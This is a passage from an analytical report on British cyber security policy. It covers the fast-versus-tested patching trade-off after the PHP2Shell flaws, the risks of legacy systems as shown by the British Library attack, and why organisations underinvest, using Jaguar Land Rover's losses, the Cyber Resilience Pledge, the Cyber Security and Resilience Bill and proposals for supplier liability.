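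The same day, PHP's developers disclosed a third flaw but left the fix for a routine release because the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). This was sensible prioritising by a supplier, and it spared the owners of millions of websites a second emergency in a week.

The episode was a qualified success for defenders. Researchers using AI found the flaws, the developers fixed them, and a vast number of owners installed the patches within days. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. But conditions were close to ideal for a fast response, because the flaws had a memorable name, government alerts and news coverage. None of the thousand Linux fixes in a month gets that attention. An organisation following the 14-day rule could have waited until 4 November, 18 days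 after the first recorded attempt, and still met the Cyber Essentials requirements.

### When the patch does the damage

The main objection to patching so quickly is that patches sometimes break things. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. GP surgeries in England lost access to patient records and appointments. The update was to security software rather than a patch for a vulnerability, but it reached the computers automatically and at once, as the NCSC recommends.

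Factories and hospitals have the most to lose from rushed patching. A chemical plant may run for months between planned shutdowns, and restarting a controller mid-batch can ruin the product or injure someone. A hospital often can't update the computer inside a scanner until the manufacturer approves the change, because the software is part of a medical device. Updating it without approval might void the warranty and endanger patients.

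Whether to delay a patch for testing depends partly on how the expected losses from an outage and a break-in compare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a week of testing reduces the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and that an outage would cost £50,000. Testing then saves an average of £750. If a break-in would cost £1 million, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. The chance may well be that low for a laboratory server that only staff can reach, but it almost certainly wasn't for a website with one of the PHP flaws in late October. Waiting makes sense much more often in a hospital, where an outage could cost as much as a break-in.

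Organisations can reduce the risk without waiting a week. In a *staged release*, staff install the patch on ten computers in the morning, on a hundred in the afternoon if nothing has gone wrong, and on the rest the next day. A faulty patch then stops ten people working instead of a thousand. This suits offices with many similar computers. A factory with only one controller can't stage the release, but its engineers can test the patch on a spare if they have one.

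*Temporary shielding* blocks the requests that would exploit a vulnerable program, usually with a rule on a firewall or web server, without changing the program itself. During the PHP emergency, the developer Vincent Schmalbach published two such settings. One blocked the type of request that browsers use to upload files, which would also have stopped customers from uploading anything. When somebody suggested that the other setting might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that the only mitigation was to patch or upgrade (quoted in Tsai). Schmalbach recommended the settings only for the few hours until the patches came out.

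This kind of shield depends on knowing what the malicious request looks like, and attackers can often rephrase it. For a factory controller that can't be restarted until spring, it is more reliable to cut off every connection the machine doesn't need, as British shops did with their freezers.

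## Outdated technology and how to replace it

Horne's demand for renewal is about equipment that no longer gets patches. If the maker of a factory controller stopped writing patches in 2012, the owner has to replace the controller or protect it some other way. A controller that is still supported but can't be restarted until spring can be patched then.

### What counts as outdated

The technology department, DSIT, defines legacy systems broadly. Its definition, which Computer Weekly quotes, covers products that have reached the end of their life, have lost the supplier's support, are "impossible to update", are "no longer cost-effective" or are otherwise too risky. Cost has little to do with security, since a payroll system can be secure and still waste money. A narrower definition is enough for Horne's argument: a system is outdated if its supplier no longer supports it, or if nobody can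 update or secure it in practice.

Age alone doesn't make a system outdated on this definition. People often lump together four situations that need different remedies:

| Situation | Example | Outdated? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old but supported | A 12-year-old server that still gets patches | No | Keep patching, and plan for the day support ends |
| Supported but unpatched | A new server with three updates waiting | No | Install the updates |
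| Out of support | A server program whose maker stopped issuing patches last year | Yes | Newer software, often on the same machine |
| Impossible to update without replacing a machine | A steel press with a built-in computer too weak for current software | Yes | Replace the machine, or isolate it |

Guidance from the Government of Canada (2023) describes the risk of using old equipment as minimal while the vendor still supports it, although the owner has to install the patches.

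A hospital scanner can be outdated by the narrow definition even if its manufacturer still services it. For example, its software might run only on Windows 7, for which Microsoft ended free patches in January 2020. The hospital can't fix this alone. In *Data Security Standard 8*, NHS Digital recognises that clinical software may depend on an unsupported version of Windows, and tells hospitals to press the supplier for a timetable. If that fails, it tells them to assess the risk and, where appropriate, treat the machine as "unmanaged and untrusted".

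A bank's mainframe, the large central computer that handles its accounts, often isn't outdated. IBM still builds new mainframes and patches their operating system, and the latest models can run programs written in the 1970s. *Crossed Wires* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) nevertheless lists bank mainframes, along with hospital equipment, as outdated technology that leaves infrastructure exposed. The greater danger is a shortage of programmers who understand the bank's software. If the last one who understands the loans system retires, the bank may be unable to change it safely, which would make the system outdated in practice even with full support from IBM.

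A factory controller could belong in any row of the table. If it is due to be updated during the spring shutdown, it is merely unpatched. But if the current software needs a faster processor than the one built into a 2006 steel press, the factory has to replace the control unit and perhaps the whole press. The update can then cost as much as a new machine, which helps explain why such controllers stay in use for decades.

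### Why old systems stay dangerous

Attackers keep learning about flaws in unsupported products because a new version of a program usually reuses much of the old code. A patch for version 9 may lead them to the same mistake in version 6, which will never get a fix. As AI gets better at finding flaws in current products, it will also reveal more about discontinued ones. Owners of websites running old versions of PHP faced this problem in October.

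Many old programs accept only passwords because they were designed before passkeys existed. Some keep hardly any record of who logged in, so an intruder can go unnoticed and investigators later have little evidence. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, says that few people have the skills to maintain such systems.

Old systems are also hard to restore after an attack. An organisation recovering from ransomware normally wipes its servers, reinstalls the programs and loads its data from backups. A discontinued program may have no installer and no supplier to provide one, and it may not run on a modern server.

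### The British Library

The October 2023 attack on the British Library is the best-documented British example, because the Library published a frank review of it, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024).

Investigators traced the first sign of an intruder to 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October. Monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity within the hour, and at 01:15 it alerted the IT security manager, who extended the block and ran a scan that found nothing. Colleagues who checked the logs that morning saw nothing obviously malicious, so they unblocked the account and reset its password. Early on Saturday, 440 gigabytes of data left the network. At 07:35 a member of the technology team was unable to log in.

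A ransomware gang called Rhysida claimed the attack. It copied nearly half a million documents, encrypted or destroyed many of the Library's servers, and published the data when the Library refused to pay.

The attackers destroyed so much evidence that nobody can be certain how they got in. The earliest unauthorised access that investigators found was on a terminal server, which contractors and the Library's own administrators used to work remotely. The Library had installed it in February 2020 to replace a remote-access system that it considered not secure enough, so the server wasn't old. It had a firewall, antivirus software and hardened settings, but it didn't require MFA. The Library thinks the attackers most likely obtained or guessed the password of a privileged account, and that the lack of MFA probably helped them.

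The case is therefore weak evidence that outdated technology lets attackers in, but strong evidence that it makes an attack worse. The Library's network had grown piece by piece since the 1970s, and its layout gave the intruders access to more systems than a modern design would have. Staff had to move data between some of the older applications by hand, which left extra copies of personal details on the network for the attackers to find. Newer security software stopped the encryption on laptops and desktops, but older software on the servers did not.

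The worst effect was on recovery. The Library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working servers to restore them to. It couldn't bring back its main library system in its old form, because some software was no longer available and some wouldn't run on the new, more secure servers. The Library's email, finance and payroll systems, which ran in the cloud, carried on almost as normal.

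The British Library restored a searchable catalogue eleven weeks after the attack, but full recovery has taken far longer than the 18 months it had planned. In December 2025, more than two years after the attack, it chose a supplier for a new digital preservation system for about £2.4 million before VAT, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The Library's *Cyber-attack recovery update* describes services as still being restored.

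The National Audit Office reported that the Library put the costs directly attributable to the attack at £600,000 by March 2024. *Key resilience lessons*, published by Databarracks, which sells recovery services, gives a later figure of at least £7 million. The larger figure may include systems the Library already planned to replace, since its board had set money aside for renewal before the attack.

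### How much there is

The government has counted its legacy systems twice in recent years. The National Audit Office published the results for March 2024. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, published a figure for January 2025, reported by the technology news site DIGIT. Computing's *Legacy tech is blocking UK government’s AI plans, says watchdog* also gives the number of highest-risk systems and how many lacked funding.

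| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | At least 228 | Legacy systems that departments reported |
| March 2024 | 63 (28% of 228) | Rated red, meaning that serious problems are likely and would do great harm |
| March 2024 | 120 (53% of 228) | Had no fully funded plan for fixing them |
| January 2025 | 319 | Legacy systems in use across departments |
| March 2025 (reported) | 72 | Highest-risk systems |
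| March 2025 (reported) | 21 (29% of 72) | Highest-risk systems without the promised funding |

The rise from 228 to 319 systems may only mean that departments searched more thoroughly. If the 72 highest-risk systems are the red-rated ones among the 319, the number rated red rose, but their share of the total fell to 23%.

Many speeches and headlines cite a different 28%, the share of systems classed as legacy. In February 2026 the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the *State of digital government review* had classed 28% of public sector systems as legacy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). In June, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2026), Murray gave "at least 28%" as the share for central government. The public sector also includes councils, hospitals and police forces, so the figure can't safely be used for both.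 The *State of digital government review* also found that 28% of red-rated systems lacked money for repairs.

It is unclear how much has improved since, as DSIT stopped collecting the figures in 2025 because of the burden on departments. In April 2026 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, therefore told the House of Lords that no comprehensive account of what had been fixed was available (Parallel Parliament). DSIT's *Understanding our digital systems* records that in May the department postponed its June deadline for gathering better data.

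GovAssure, the government's main security checking scheme, has independent reviewers examine departments' most important systems. It left out legacy systems because many of its recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. The National Audit Office found that the government therefore had no detailed assessment of how dangerous these systems were or how well departments had isolated them.

The evidence on private firms is more limited. *The end of 'rip and replace'?* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a September survey that found businesses were keeping legacy technology and that upgrading existing equipment was popular again. This could be good or bad for security, depending on whether the upgraded equipment still gets patches.

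### A renewal programme in order

The first job is to make an inventory of who owns each system, when its support ends, what it connects to and what would stop working without it. About 15% of public bodies can't describe their own legacy technology accurately, according to *From legacy to leadership* (Ganesharatnam and Hill, 2026), cited in City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*. The report is by the think tank Re:State, with support from Ark Data Centres, which has a commercial interest in government moving its computers. Network scans find machines that are switched on, and old invoices can reveal others that the IT department never knew about.

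The next step is to rank the systems by how easily an attacker could reach them and how much harm an attack would cause. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Obsolete products* prioritises products that face the internet, protect other systems or hold sensitive information, which is close to the order in which the NCSC recommends patching systems.

British departments have ranked their outdated systems differently. DSIT scores each system from 1 to 6 on seven criteria, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. The scores measure a system's condition rather than how much depends on it. An archive of old parking permits on a disconnected computer could therefore score worse than an online benefits system, although the benefits system should come first. DSIT has since told MPs that it can't turn the 2024 data into a ranked list for the whole government.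 Its reasons include incomplete coverage and a lack of updates, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

Then the organisation has to choose what to do with each system:

| Choice | Main costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retire | Staff time, archiving, wiping disks | Something else turns out to depend on it |
| Replace | New system, moving the data, retraining, running both for a while | Delays, overspending, an outage on the day of the switch |
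| Move to a supplier's servers | Migration, then a subscription | Old flaws or weak passwords move too |
| Isolate until replacement | Network equipment, monitoring, slower work | Somebody reconnects it, or the replacement never comes |

*Retiring* a system is usually cheapest, and it removes the risk completely. But a server that nobody has logged in to for a year may still produce a file that the payroll system collects every month. SC Media UK's *NCSC Issues Guidance for Secure IT Asset Retirement* reported the NCSC's warning that decommissioning "can have broader impacts than are immediately apparent". According to DIGIT, the agency therefore wants a plan for reversing the change, including who would do it and how they would check that it had worked. A cautious owner might switch the server off for two months before wiping its disks.

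*Replacing* a system costs the most. The British Library's new preservation system has a six-year contract for £2.4 million, or about £400,000 a year, not counting the time of the Library's own staff. Starting early makes replacement easier. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to begin planning when the vendor announces that it will stop selling the product, which often happens years before support ends.

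When a firm moves to the cloud by replacing its old email server with a managed email service, the supplier becomes responsible for patching. But copying a discontinued program onto a rented server leaves all the program's flaws in place. Even with a well-run service, the customer still has to manage accounts and passwords. The British Library expects to rely much more on the cloud, but says the move "simply transforms" its risks into ones that should be easier to manage.

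*Isolating* means cutting a system off from everything it doesn't need. A hospital could let its scanner send images to one server and block every other connection. British officials wrote the *Obsolete platforms security guidance* for public bodies stuck with unsupported software, and later withdrew it from the government website. It also recommends blocking USB sticks and turning old computers into *thin clients*, which display programs running on another machine. Staff can then browse the web through a patched server, and the old PC never opens a web page itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Legacy IT management* adds better logging, MFA and limits on the hours when a system is available.

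The Australian and Canadian agencies both treat these measures as temporary. NCSC's *Decommissioning assets* also warns that unsupported equipment can pose "an unacceptable risk", and refers readers to separate guidance on obsolete products. However, temporary measures tend to last. An isolated machine attracts less attention once it seems safe, and exceptions build up as they do in a firewall. According to TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology*, Re:State also found that public bodies pile temporary fixes on top of old systems, which makes the eventual upgrade harder.

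### A plan by Monday lunch

In a BBC interview, which Ingham reported in Business Matters on Monday 7 December, Horne demanded that large organisations have board-level renewal programmes "by Monday lunch". He complained that Britain had "layered technology upon technology upon technology" without keeping it current, which left systems complex and hard to secure. Ingham doesn't quote him on how big a "large organisation" is, what the programme should contain or when it should finish.

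The British Library would have met this demand before the attack. In 2022, its board approved a major programme to replace the main library system. That same year, the Library lost its Cyber Essentials Plus certificate because its older systems couldn't meet a revised standard. It had also bought new server equipment, but the attack came before the work was finished.

Worse, the prospect of renewal gave the Library a reason to put off basic protection. When it introduced MFA for its cloud services in 2020, it left out logins to its in-house servers, partly because of cost and practicality, "pending further renewal of the Library's infrastructure". In late 2022, managers noted the risk of contractors' access and planned to review it in 2024, after improvements to the servers and storage. Both decisions were understandable, since organisations are reluctant to pay to secure equipment that is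 due for replacement, but the old servers stayed in use for more than three years.

A programme that reports to the board is therefore a sensible minimum, but the board also needs to know what will protect each old system until it is replaced. The plan may be doing harm if the organisation uses it as a reason to leave a system unprotected until then.

The government isn't setting a good example. In October it promised an action plan, due by the end of 2026, for setting up a taskforce on modernising old systems, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Ganesharatnam and Hill had called for such a taskforce in May.

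### Objections to replacing old systems

Replacing a working system can cause the disruption it is meant to prevent. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend, and up to 1.9 million lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists several government projects that overspent or under-delivered, including the National Programme for IT in the NHS. It also names Horizon, the Post Office accounting system that led to a miscarriage of justice.

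This is a good argument for replacing systems slowly, one at a time, with the old one ready to take over again if the new one fails, but a weaker one for keeping old ones. An organisation that plans a migration can choose the date and rehearse, whereas the British Library had to replace or rebuild many systems at once, when its old ones were already wrecked. New software also has undiscovered flaws, but its supplier will probably fix them once they're found.

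Attacking a very old system once meant finding a specialist in a forgotten programming language, but an AI model can now read the code and the manual. This probably weakens the argument that such systems are safe because hardly anyone understands them. The same ability should make replacement cheaper, and DSIT has been testing AI coding assistants on the government's own legacy systems.

The strongest objection is that isolation often costs much less. Comtek's *End-of-Life Infrastructure* (2026) argues that what matters about unsupported equipment is whether its owner can run it securely "within a defined risk framework". Comtek makes money from keeping older network equipment going, but its point is fair, as the factory's press illustrates. Suppose a new press costs £400,000, while isolating the old one costs £15,000 at first and £10,000 a year for monitoring. Over ten years, isolation costs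 £115,000, which saves £28,500 a year compared with replacement. If an attack that stopped the press would cost £1 million, replacement pays for itself on security grounds only if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 2.85 percentage points. Replacing a press that has no connection to the outside world very probably wouldn't reduce the risk by that much.

The cost comparison changes for a system that has to stay connected, such as a council's benefits website, because it can't do its job in isolation. Running costs matter too. Murray told Parliament that legacy systems cost around 40% more to maintain than modern alternatives, although some of that gap may exist because the oldest systems do the most complicated work. DSIT is building a model of the costs of keeping legacy systems and of leaving them unfixed, but has delayed it from January to autumn 2026, according to Beyond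 the Vote (2026). Without such a model, departments have to make these choices largely by guesswork.

New systems can also be badly run. The server through which Rhysida probably entered the British Library was less than four years old and had replaced a worse system. Modern equipment makes good security possible, but someone still has to enable its security features. Requiring a second proof of identity on that server would probably have helped the Library more in October 2023 than any of the new systems it was waiting for.

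## Why organisations underinvest and who should pay

The British Library left multi-factor authentication off its own servers partly to save money. We can't judge from the attack alone whether that was a bad decision or an unlucky one. Horne's fourth premise, that organisations underinvest, is just as hard to judge, because the value of protection depends on whose losses we count. A board may misjudge what an attack would cost its own company, or it may judge that correctly and still spend too little for the country as a whole, because other people would bear much of the damage.

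Warnings and training should help a board that has misjudged the risk. But a board that has weighed the costs and benefits correctly will spend more only if somebody changes them, for example with a fine, a subsidy or the threat of losing a contract.

### Boards that misjudge the risk

Horne mostly blames poor judgement, and the NCSC has taken this view for years. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog that summarised an earlier Annual Review, the agency thought boards often failed to understand how likely an attack was, what it could do to the business, and how far the company could prevent it or recover from it.

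A government survey of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, supported the second of these. The government press release *UK Boards of biggest firms must do more to be cyber aware* reported that many boards still didn't understand what an attack would do to their business. But the release dates from Theresa May's government, which left office in 2019, and directors have since seen attacks bring several household names to a standstill.

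Marks & Spencer lost hundreds of millions of pounds in a 2025 attack and later joined the government's voluntary security scheme at its launch. One attack is weak evidence about the odds of another, so a company that acts only after being hit probably underrated the risk beforehand, though it may just want to reassure its customers.

In a survey by the insurance broker Marsh, cited by Hinton, most British retailers that had suffered cyber disruption said they were overspending on cyber security. They could be right about the total and still be neglecting Horne's priorities. A retailer might buy five overlapping security products but keep a fifteen-year-old stock system, because the products come out of the security budget and nobody has a budget for replacing the system.

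Both explanations fit public bodies less well. Comhairle nan Eilean Siar knew about the risk because it had a list of its weaknesses, and it has no shareholders who would profit from ignoring them. A more likely reason is that a new server competes with care homes and school repairs for this year's money, while the attack it would prevent may never come. That is still underinvestment, but telling councillors about the danger won't increase their budget.

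### Who bore Jaguar Land Rover's losses

Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms the livelihoods of fishermen downstream. Poor cyber security can also create externalities, because a company that has to stop trading after an attack also stops buying from its suppliers.

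The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in August 2025 is the standard British example of a cyber attack whose costs spread beyond the victim. JLR's £196 million in direct costs and the Cyber Monitoring Centre's £1.9 billion estimate for the whole country count different things, so the £1.7 billion difference between them is not a measure of what JLR's weak defences cost everyone else.

According to DW, the Centre is an independent non-profit funded by the insurance industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains that the Centre's analysts add up six kinds of cost, including lost business, the emergency response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers. They then estimate how many people the incident affected and place it on a five-point scale, with JLR's in category 3.

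JLR had to stop production at Solihull, Halewood and Wolverhampton, and the disruption affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. The Centre estimated that the five-week halt cost JLR about £108 million a week, or about £540 million. To this it added recovery costs, a slow restart, and the losses of parts makers, dealers and local businesses. Computer Weekly gave a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and reported that the total might go higher.

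JLR itself bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, mainly as lost earnings and recovery expenses, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience*. On the Centre's estimate, JLR therefore lost more than £950 million, nearly five times the direct costs the company reported, and the externality, meaning the loss to others, was less than £950 million.

| Figure | What it counts |
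|---|---|
| £196 million | Direct cyber-related costs that JLR reported |
| More than £950 million | All of JLR's losses, including lost earnings |
| Less than £950 million | Losses of suppliers, dealers and other businesses |
| £1.9 billion | The total for the country |

Even this may overstate the externality. A customer who waited until January for a Range Rover only delayed the sale, and one who bought a British-built Mini instead helped other British suppliers. But some firms suffered much worse than average. Hinton cites a haulier that lost £390,000 in the first month. The NCSC's Review says the attack contributed to growth of only 0.1% in the British economy that quarter.

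Suppose a security measure would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. It would be worth about £19 million a year to the country and about £10 million to JLR. If it cost £15 million a year, JLR would be right to refuse it on commercial grounds, although Britain as a whole would lose. If it cost £6 million, JLR should buy it out of self-interest alone.

But a board that counted only the £196 million would value the same measure at about £2 million, and would reject it even at £6 million. So in JLR's case, ignoring lost sales would distort the decision more than ignoring the suppliers. This supports Horne's emphasis on judgement, at least for manufacturers, which suffer heavily when their own production stops. We don't know what JLR's board actually assumed.

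JLR needed a government-backed loan package after the attack, according to *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025), a comment from the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House. Ministers had good reasons to protect thousands of jobs at suppliers. But if large companies come to expect such help from taxpayers, they have less reason to pay for protection.

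### The £14.7 billion estimate

The Review also estimates that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. That figure comes from research for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*. The government says that a significant attack costs a business almost £195,000 on average, and that the annual total excludes wider disruption to the economy.

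Dividing the total by the average gives about 75,000 significant attacks a year. That is believable, since it is roughly one for every eight businesses that would report a breach or attack if the government's survey were scaled up to all 1.4 million employers. But the total also depends on the average, and a few enormous losses in a sample can raise that a lot. If the true average were £100,000, the same number of attacks would cost about £7.5 billion.

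Because the £14.7 billion leaves out wider disruption, it mostly leaves out the externality. It also can't be compared directly with JLR's £1.9 billion, which includes that disruption. The UK government's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences* also gives £14.7 billion as the annual revenue of Britain's cyber security industry, but the two figures are unrelated.

Neither national estimate shows that organisations underinvest, because preventing the losses might have cost more than the losses themselves. To support Horne's premise, we'd need to know how much of the £14.7 billion organisations could have avoided by spending less than they lost, and nobody has published a good estimate of that. The best evidence of underinvestment comes from individual cases, such as the freezer controllers with factory passwords, where protection would have cost almost nothing.

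### Suppliers that profit from insecure products

In complaining about weak incentives, Ollie Whitehouse puts more of the blame on the firms that make technology. He made the same complaint in a 2024 speech, according to Martin (2026) in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The NCSC also raised the issue that year, giving market incentives their own section in its Annual Review.

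Whitehouse argues that careful vendors lose sales because buyers can see a product's price but not the quality of its code. Suppose one company sells a remote-access gateway for £8,000, and a rival that spends more on checking its code charges £10,000. Most buyers will choose the cheaper one, and the rival will have to cut its checking or leave the market. In its impact assessment for the Bill, the government accepts part of this argument, referring to "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers".

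If the cheap gateway has a flaw, customers bear most of the loss, and software licences commonly limit what they can claim. The externality for a supplier can therefore be close to the whole loss, whereas JLR bore more than half of its own. Suppose a flaw costs 20,000 customers an average of £500 each, and finding it before release would have cost the supplier £2 million. By not looking, the supplier saves that £2 million while its customers lose £10 million.

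RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy* argues that too few organisations have a market incentive or legal duty to meet minimum standards, and that technology vendors rarely have a reason to invest in security. If that is right, "tech on the cheap" describes the products on sale as well as what organisations choose to buy. A council can't choose to pay more for a secure product if it can't tell which products are secure.

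Whitehouse's explanation is weaker for old equipment. A hospital that still runs a program eleven years after the maker stopped patching it can't put all the blame on the maker, which probably gave several years' notice.

### Four remedies

The government is trying to deal with both causes at once, and its remedies differ mainly in who pays.

| Remedy | Who pays | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
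| Letters, speeches and the Cyber Resilience Pledge | Organisations that volunteer | Launched in July, with about 170 signatories by October |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services and their important suppliers | Near the end of its passage through Parliament |
| Liability for insecure products | Technology suppliers, and customers through higher prices | Consultation promised for 2027 |
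| NERV Centre and Cyber Shield | Taxpayers | £130 million allocated in October |

### Letters and the Pledge

On 13 October 2025, ministers wrote to the chief executives and chairs of leading companies, asking them to take "the necessary steps" to protect their own businesses and the wider economy (UK government, *Making cyber security a board responsibility*, 2025). By mentioning the wider economy, ministers were appealing to directors to care about the externality, although directors' main legal duty is to their own company.

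The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) turned the letter into a list of promises with deadlines. A company that signs must register for the NCSC's Early Warning service within one month and put every board member through the agency's training within three months. It must also audit which of its suppliers have Cyber Essentials certificates, show the board the results, and decide, based on risk, which suppliers need one.

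The supplier audit is probably the most valuable promise. In one UK government survey, only 11% of businesses assessed the risks from their immediate suppliers, according to *Government response to the call for views on the code of practice*. The audit is also the most expensive promise for a company with thousands of suppliers, which may help explain the turnout.

Fewer than 15 of the FTSE 350, or about 4%, were among the 70 founding signatories on 7 July 2026, The Record reported. The companies had received a personal letter almost nine months earlier. Twenty of the 70 were large government suppliers that had received a separate invitation, and the department didn't say whether refusing would have affected their contracts.

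Tesco, BT, Whitbread, Serco, Hikma Pharmaceuticals and Harbour Energy have since joined, according to updates to the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) list, which had grown to about 170 names by 6 October. They would bring the FTSE 350 share to roughly 6%. Most of the other newcomers are small IT and security firms, which can use the Pledge to advertise. The September issue of DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) described the signatories as coming "from every corner of the British economy", which is true but makes the list sound more representative than it is.

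Uptake of the Pledge is a poor measure of security. Large companies that haven't signed may still be secure. Jamie MacColl, a senior research fellow at RUSI, told The Record that he would be surprised if most of the FTSE 350 didn't already meet an equivalent standard, often through a certificate with many more controls. The Pledge also has no means of enforcement, so a company could sign it and change nothing. The low uptake does, however, show how little a ministerial letter can achieve.

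Several outside experts had made the same point before the Pledge existed. Responding to the 2025 Review, Jarnecki (2025) pointed to a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents and questioned whether the national strategy was "moving the dial fast enough". Chatham House argued the same month that many companies would keep treating security as a cost burden unless regulation, incentives and enforcement backed up the guidance. Both comments came before ministers introduced the Bill and before nationally significant incidents fell to 80, so they can't be read as verdicts on the 2026 Review. If the fall is real, it weakens Jarnecki's argument from rising incidents but doesn't affect Chatham House's argument about enforcement.

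MacColl sees a pattern in British cyber policy, in which a consultation leads to a code of practice, then a voluntary pledge and finally regulation. A disappointing pledge may help ministers justify regulation, because they can say they tried a voluntary approach first.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

O'Sullivan explains that the Bill would extend Britain's existing cyber rules to data centres, managed IT providers and critical suppliers. A managed IT provider runs computer systems for other companies, so one break-in can expose hundreds of them. Regulating these providers is therefore a sensible first step if the aim is to reduce the harm that one organisation's weak security does to others.

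Regulated organisations would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Significant incidents would include serious intrusions that hadn't yet disrupted anything. Data centres, managed IT providers and certain digital services would also have to tell customers the incident had probably harmed.

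Reporting attacks helps with both possible causes of underinvestment. Directors could judge the risk better if they knew how often similar companies were attacked, and a quick warning lets other potential victims check their own systems. A company that keeps quiet avoids embarrassment but leaves other companies at greater risk. However, notices to customers will create another problem, because a genuine email telling them to change their passwords looks much like phishing. Exclaimer, which sells email software, found that 46% of the British adults it surveyed had doubted whether a message they received was genuine.

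As introduced in November 2025, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures. The limit for lesser ones was £10 million or 2%. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could face a fine of £40 million, which gives a board that had been ignoring other people's losses a financial reason to prevent them, but only if the company thinks somebody will check. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* recommends charging regulated companies an annual fee to fund enforcement, and making boards legally accountable for cyber risk.

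Parliament has considered going further. Peers debated personal liability for executives, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that the government floated more measures for essential services in August, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

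The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. In July, The Record reported that nobody expected enforcement before 2028. Horne's forecast was for the coming months, so the Bill can do little about the rise he fears unless it leads companies to prepare early.

The scope O'Sullivan describes also doesn't cover carmakers or supermarkets. JLR, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, whose losses did much to make the case for tougher law, would mostly fall outside it, though a managed IT provider that worked for them would be covered.

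### Making suppliers liable

In his Budget of 28 October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document. Martin reports that no British government had formally promised to examine the question before. The Treasury hasn't said which department will run the consultation, or whether ministers want to let victims sue, impose duties on suppliers, or both.

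In November 2025 the Commons Business and Trade Committee called for the government's code of practice for software security to be made legally binding, with penalties. The code is currently voluntary and companies monitor their own compliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity*. The Bill in its present form places no duties on software developers.

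The case for making suppliers liable is that they can usually prevent the damage most cheaply, because fixing one product costs less than having 20,000 customers protect themselves. Liability would also "push the cost currently borne by society" back onto the companies responsible, as The Record put it. Suppliers would pass some of that cost on in higher prices. That is partly the aim, because the gateway's £8,000 price did not include the cost of the break-in.

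The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has argued that such measures would stifle innovation. The group has an interest in opposing them, but they do raise real difficulties. All large programs contain mistakes, so a law has to define how much care is enough, and American proposals stalled for years over this question. Courts would also have to divide the blame when a supplier shipped a flaw and issued a patch in two days, but the customer ignored the patch for a year. Much important software, including PHP, is free, and volunteers who faced lawsuits over mistakes might reasonably stop working on it.

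The EU has already chosen to hold makers of insecure products responsible. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with the main duties starting in December 2027. Separate EU rules, which member states must adopt this month, extend strict liability to software, including for defects caused by missing security updates, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. British firms that sell in the EU will have to comply anyway, so matching British rules would add less cost than the industry's objections suggest.

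The Law Commission of England and Wales is consulting until 14 January on whether to treat software and AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The change would be of limited help, because the Act covers injury and damage to private property but not a factory's lost sales.

Ministers may also hesitate to upset American suppliers. Ingham reports that in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, resisted calls for compulsory testing of AI models and said Britain risked losing access to the most advanced technology if it imposed restrictions alone. Software companies could make a similar argument against liability. Any new law would also probably apply only to future products, so it wouldn't help the owner of a gateway that is already installed.

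### What taxpayers are buying

The Budget put £154 million of new money into cyber defences. The largest share, £70 million, is for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre at the NCSC, which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

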